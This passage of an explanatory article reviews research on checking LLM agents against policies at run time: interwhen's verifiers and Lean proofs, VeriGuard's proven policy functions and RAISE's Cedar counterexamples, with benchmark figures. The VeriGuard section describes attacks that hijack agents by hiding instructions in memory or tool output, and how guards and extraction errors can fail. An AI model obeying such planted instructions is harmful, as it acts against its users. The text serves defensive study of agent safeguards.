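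If the payment source hasn't come up yet, the verifier returns "unknown" and the call goes ahead. A rule therefore has no effect when the system lacks the values to check it.

This example simplifies the shop's rule. The full rule also allows refunds to an existing gift card, so the test `refund_target == payment_source` would block some refunds that the shop permits.

### Checking while the model works

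In the second phase, the system extracts the values the verifiers need. This is easy for tool calls, which have named fields, but harder for a model's reasoning, which is free text. For reasoning, interwhen *forks* the generating model, so that a second copy starts from the text so far and writes the current state in a fixed format.

In one task, the model has to count the right turns on a path through a maze. The forked copy lists the moves the model has traced so far, and a Python program checks them against the maze. In the experiments, this check ran after every 40 paragraph breaks.

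The original copy keeps writing during the check. If no verifier returns "false", it carries on without delay. Otherwise, the system discards everything written since the fork, adds the feedback and lets the model continue from there. Some of the feedback is in the first person, as if the model had noticed the mistake itself (for example, "Wait, I made an error at Step 4"). After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer.

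The system holds any action that changes data until the checks finish, because discarding the model's text wouldn't undo an action such as cancelling an order. In the experiments with agents, the system didn't need to fork, because ordinary code read the tool calls and a small 3-billion-parameter model extracted the remaining values from the user's message.

### Proofs that tie a verifier to its rule

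A generated verifier can go wrong in two ways. The model may misread the rule, or it may write code that doesn't match its own reading. A variant of interwhen uses the proof assistant Lean to exclude the second kind of error. For each rule, the model writes a formal version, a verifier and a proof that the two agree. For the full refund rule, the proof has to establish that, for every refund method $m$,

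$$\text{verifier}(m) = \text{true} \iff m \text{ is the original payment method or a gift card}.$$

If Lean rejects the proof, the model tries again. People then have to review only the formal rules, which are shorter than the code.

Bhat and colleagues compared all 20 rules of the telecom policy with their formal versions and found no mismatches. This is encouraging, but they had built the system themselves, and nobody planted errors to test whether the reviewers would notice. Programmers in the study by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues often missed such errors.

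An agent completed 83.8% of the telecom tasks with the Lean verifiers and 87.7% with Python verifiers that people had checked by hand. The proofs replaced most of the manual checking, with a modest drop in performance.

### Where the rise from 32% to 87% came from

The telecom tasks come from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service work. In the main experiment, Qwen3-30B had all the customer's information from the start and attempted each of 114 tasks four times.

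| Source of the verifiers | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No verifiers | 32.2% |
| The user's request only | 38.7% |
| The policy only | 42.1% |
| The policy, extended after failures on practice tasks | 71.1% |
| The extended policy and the user's request | 87.7% |

The policy as written accounts for only 10 of the 55 percentage points. The largest gain came after the researchers added rules that the benchmark enforced but the policy didn't contain, then generated the verifiers again. For example, the policy let agents add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. To find the missing rules, the researchers ran the agent on ten practice tasks, none of which were in the test set.

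For the last step, a small model read each request and listed the tool calls needed to fulfil it. A verifier checked that the agent had made them all before it finished. This check added almost 17 points on top of the extended policy, but only 6.5 on its own, probably because an agent can take every required action and still break a rule.

The same verifiers also helped other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 47.1% to 84.3%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 71.5% to 94.7%. In a harder version, where a simulated customer controls part of the equipment and the agent has to give instructions, Qwen3-30B rose from 24.6% to 55.3%.

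### Comparison with other uses of computing time

Of the eight benchmarks in the study, only VERINA, by Ye and colleagues, involves writing code. The others cover customer service, travel booking, agent safety, mazes, maps, arithmetic and logic puzzles. In some VERINA tasks the model writes a Lean function, and in others it writes the precondition and postcondition. The verifier for both is the Lean compiler, which rejects only answers that don't compile.

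The table shows Qwen3-30B's results on VERINA, with the number of tokens relative to a single ordinary attempt.

| Method | Code: correct | Code: tokens | Specifications: correct | Specifications: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.1% | 1.0 | 25.4% | 1.0 |
| Best of four attempts, chosen by the model | 56.6% | 4.0 | 27.0% | 4.0 |
| Tree search over partial solutions, scored by the model | 51.9% | 16.8 | 29.6% | 18.3 |
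| Up to four attempts, compiler checks final answers | 64.0% | 2.2 | 33.3% | 2.7 |
| interwhen, one attempt | 71.6% | 1.3 | 37.0% | 1.3 |
| interwhen, up to four attempts | 76.5% | 2.3 | 42.3% | 2.8 |

The second and third methods scored low partly because they had no compiler. The fairest comparison is between the two methods that used the compiler for up to four attempts. The one that checked drafts along the way solved 12.5 percentage points more of the coding tasks than the one that checked only final answers, using almost the same resources.

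On the mazes, interwhen reached 97.9%, compared with 88.8% for checking only final answers. But checking only final answers used no more tokens than a single attempt, so it must have rejected very few answers. The final answer to a maze question is one letter from A to D, which presumably gives a verifier little to check. On an arithmetic puzzle whose final answers are easy to check, both methods reached 99.5%, but interwhen used about a third fewer tokens.

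The coding results show that early compiler messages help a model write in a language that is difficult for it. They don't show whether verifiers derived from a policy can detect code that compiles but does the wrong thing. When a draft compiled, interwhen instructed the model to stop and submit its answer. A coding agent also works through tool calls, so a verifier could enforce a rule such as "run the tests before committing a change", but the study included no such task.

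### When the system extracts a wrong value

Even a perfect verifier gives a wrong result if it receives the wrong values, but such errors were rare. Of about 12,000 states extracted from the maze reasoning, five were wrong and 15 were missing. The small model made no errors in the 398 values it took from users' messages, though its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 changed the telecom results by less than half a percentage point.

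Bhat and colleagues use a simple model to show when extraction errors matter. At each step, an agent that has followed the policy so far breaks it with probability $\delta$, and an agent that has broken it recovers with probability $\gamma$. In the long run, the agent complies at a share $\gamma/(\gamma+\delta)$ of steps. With verifiers, this share becomes $b/(1-a+b)$, where

$$a = \beta'(1-\delta) + (1-\beta')\,\phi_{\text{safe}}, \qquad b = \beta\,\phi_{\text{fix}} + (1-\beta)\,\gamma.$$

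Here $\beta$ is the share of violations that the verifiers catch, and $\phi_{\text{fix}}$ is the probability that feedback on a violation corrects it. Similarly, $\beta'$ is the share of compliant steps that the verifiers do not flag, and $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that an agent still complies after a false alarm.

Missed violations make verifiers less useful, but they don't make the agent worse than it would be without verifiers, as long as feedback is more likely to correct a violation than the agent is to recover unaided. False alarms can make an agent worse, particularly a reliable one. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking the policy after a compliant step and a 10% chance of recovering after a violation, so that in the long run it complies at 91% of steps. Now add verifiers that catch 90% of violations, with feedback that corrects 90% of those they catch. If the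 verifiers also flag 20% of compliant steps, and half of those false alarms lead to a violation, compliance falls to 88%.

For two telecom rules that the researchers could check fully from the logs, there were no errors of either kind, and compliance rose from 62% to 100%.

### Proving the function that guards an agent (VeriGuard)

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies formal proof to code that a model has written to control what an agent may do. The user might ask that the agent never email anyone outside the company. A model then writes a Python *policy function* that allows or denies each action, along with a set of constraints on the function. One constraint might be that the function allows an email only if every recipient has a company address.

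The system first looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading. It then runs model-written unit tests on the function, and Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets the constraints. If a test or proof fails, the system sends the error back to the model for another revision.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, in which attackers try to take over an agent, for example by hiding instructions in its memory or in the output of a tool. The table gives averages over four kinds of attack for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

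| Defence | Successful attacks | Original tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| A model judges whether each action follows the policy | 0% | 40.2% |
| VeriGuard | 0% | 63.3% |

A critique also stopped every attack, so these results give no evidence that the proofs made the agent safer. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof step.

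VeriGuard's advantage was that agents completed more tasks, and much of that came from feedback. When it only blocked forbidden tool calls, agents completed 44.6% of their tasks. When it also told them which rule they had violated and asked for a new plan, they completed 63.3%. Feedback without blocking was less safe, because some agents took the forbidden action anyway and 11.9% of attacks succeeded.

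In a test of access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made every decision correctly with each of three models. On a set of web tasks with safety rules, it was right 95.1% to 97.2% of the time, slightly below the 98.4% of AGrail, which uses a model's judgement and a memory of earlier checks.

The proof applies only to the policy function. A language model still extracts the function's inputs while the agent runs, and it can get them wrong. In an example from one of VeriGuard's prompts, the text gives an email address for one recipient but only a name, Dona, for the other. The sample answer includes `dona@example.com`, which appears nowhere in the text. If Dona's real address were outside the company, a function proven correct would still approve the email. Miculicich and colleagues also point out that a model writes the constraints, so users have to check that the constraints match what they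 meant.

### Returning a counterexample (RAISE)

Access rules are code in which a small mistake can give people permissions they shouldn't have. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, study models that write such rules in Cedar, a language designed so that a solver can analyse every possible request. Under one of their requirements, a finance manager can make payments only in business hours, and the invoice must have approval unless the request comes from the corporate network. This is a natural attempt, with the parts common to both rules left out:

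```
permit (...) when { principal.isFinanceManager && context.isBusinessHours
                    && resource.invoice.status == "approved" };
permit (...) when { principal.isFinanceManager && context.onCorporateNetwork };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. The second rule doesn't check for business hours, so a manager on the corporate network can issue payments at midnight.

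A set of formal checks detects this. Some set an upper limit on what the code may allow, and others list requests it must allow. A third kind requires at least one request of a certain type to remain possible, so code that denies everything fails. Here the solver finds that the code exceeds an upper limit and returns a *counterexample*, a specific request that shows the fault:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
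| The person is a finance manager | True |
| The request comes during business hours | False |
| The request comes from the corporate network | True |

The model receives this case and a sentence stating the rule it violates. One correct repair keeps both `permit` rules and adds a `forbid` rule for payments outside business hours.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps on 375 requirements. Both models had already trained on examples of correct Cedar code.

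| Model | First attempt correct | After hearing only that it failed | After one round of detailed feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.9% | 45.3% | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.4% | 50.4% | 73.6% | 76.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the content of the feedback, since a second attempt without it helped little. The models always received the description and any available counterexample together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The same checks also graded the final code, so the feedback revealed some of the grading criteria to the models.

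RAISE is mainly meant to train models that don't need this feedback in use. During training, a model makes eight attempts at each requirement. If all of them fail, a reward for success alone teaches it nothing, so RAISE's best variant selects up to four of the most common failed checks and puts each in a separate prompt as a hint. The model makes eight new attempts with these hints, and training makes the successful ones more likely without the hint.

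This raised Qwen3.5-9B's first-attempt score from 42.9% to 46.9%, or 15 more requirements out of 375, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 46.4% to 48.0%. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller gain in particular could be luck. Two other training methods used the same descriptions of failed checks but did not improve the models by even one point.

Both trained models did better than GPT-6 Astra (33.6%) and Claude Opus 5 (30.7%), which wrote valid Cedar almost every time, but their policies often allowed too much. The comparison favours the trained models because their training examples came from the same 44 subject areas and generation process as the test.

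That process used GPT-5.5 to write the checks, and people reviewed only a sample of them, so a check could rest on a wrong reading of the policy. In the payment requirement, for example, "unless the request comes from the corporate network" could be an exception to both restrictions, including the one on business hours. If the user meant that, the code above would be correct, and the counterexample would push the model away from what the user wanted. Zhou and colleagues rule out this reading in a longer version of the requirement that lists each case.

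RAISE sends counterexamples only to the model, but they could also go to the user, much as tests do in TiCoder. A user can more easily answer "Should a manager on the corporate network be able to issue a payment at midnight?" than judge whether two Cedar rules are right.

### Vague rules, missing rules and unstated wishes

A vague rule must be made specific before a program can check it. AgentSafetyBench, another benchmark in the interwhen study, describes unsafe behaviour in general terms, such as using a tool before the agent has enough information. The model writing the verifiers turned these descriptions into lists of tools to block and tools that must be called before others.

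With these verifiers, Qwen3-30B's safety score rose from 48.8% to 58.3%, and to 72.3% with further checks based on each request. But on tasks the agent could complete safely, its helpfulness score fell from 98.2% to 95.4% and then to 89.3%. Bhat and colleagues attribute the drop to verifiers that block too much when a rule is unclear.

Rules that the policy omits are harder to notice. In the telecom example, a person comparing a formal rule that allows "at most 2 GB" with the policy would find no mismatch, and Lean would accept the proof. But an agent that added 1 GB would pass the check and still fail the task. The researchers found the gap only because the benchmark marked such attempts as failures. A company with a new policy may have no list of right answers, and would probably learn of the gap from a complaint.

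A policy also can't record what each user wants on a particular occasion. The travel-booking benchmark, VitaBench, has no policy, so interwhen splits the user's request into separate requirements, such as a date or a maximum price. A model then critiques each proposed booking by judging whether it violates any of them. The gains were smaller than on the telecom tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, and GPT-5.4 from 55.0% to 57.7%. If a traveller dislikes early flights but doesn't mention it, the system can't check bookings against that preference.

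The same is true of code. A company's programming policy might require tests, documentation and approved libraries. A program could satisfy all of these rules whichever reading of the remove-duplicates request it implemented.
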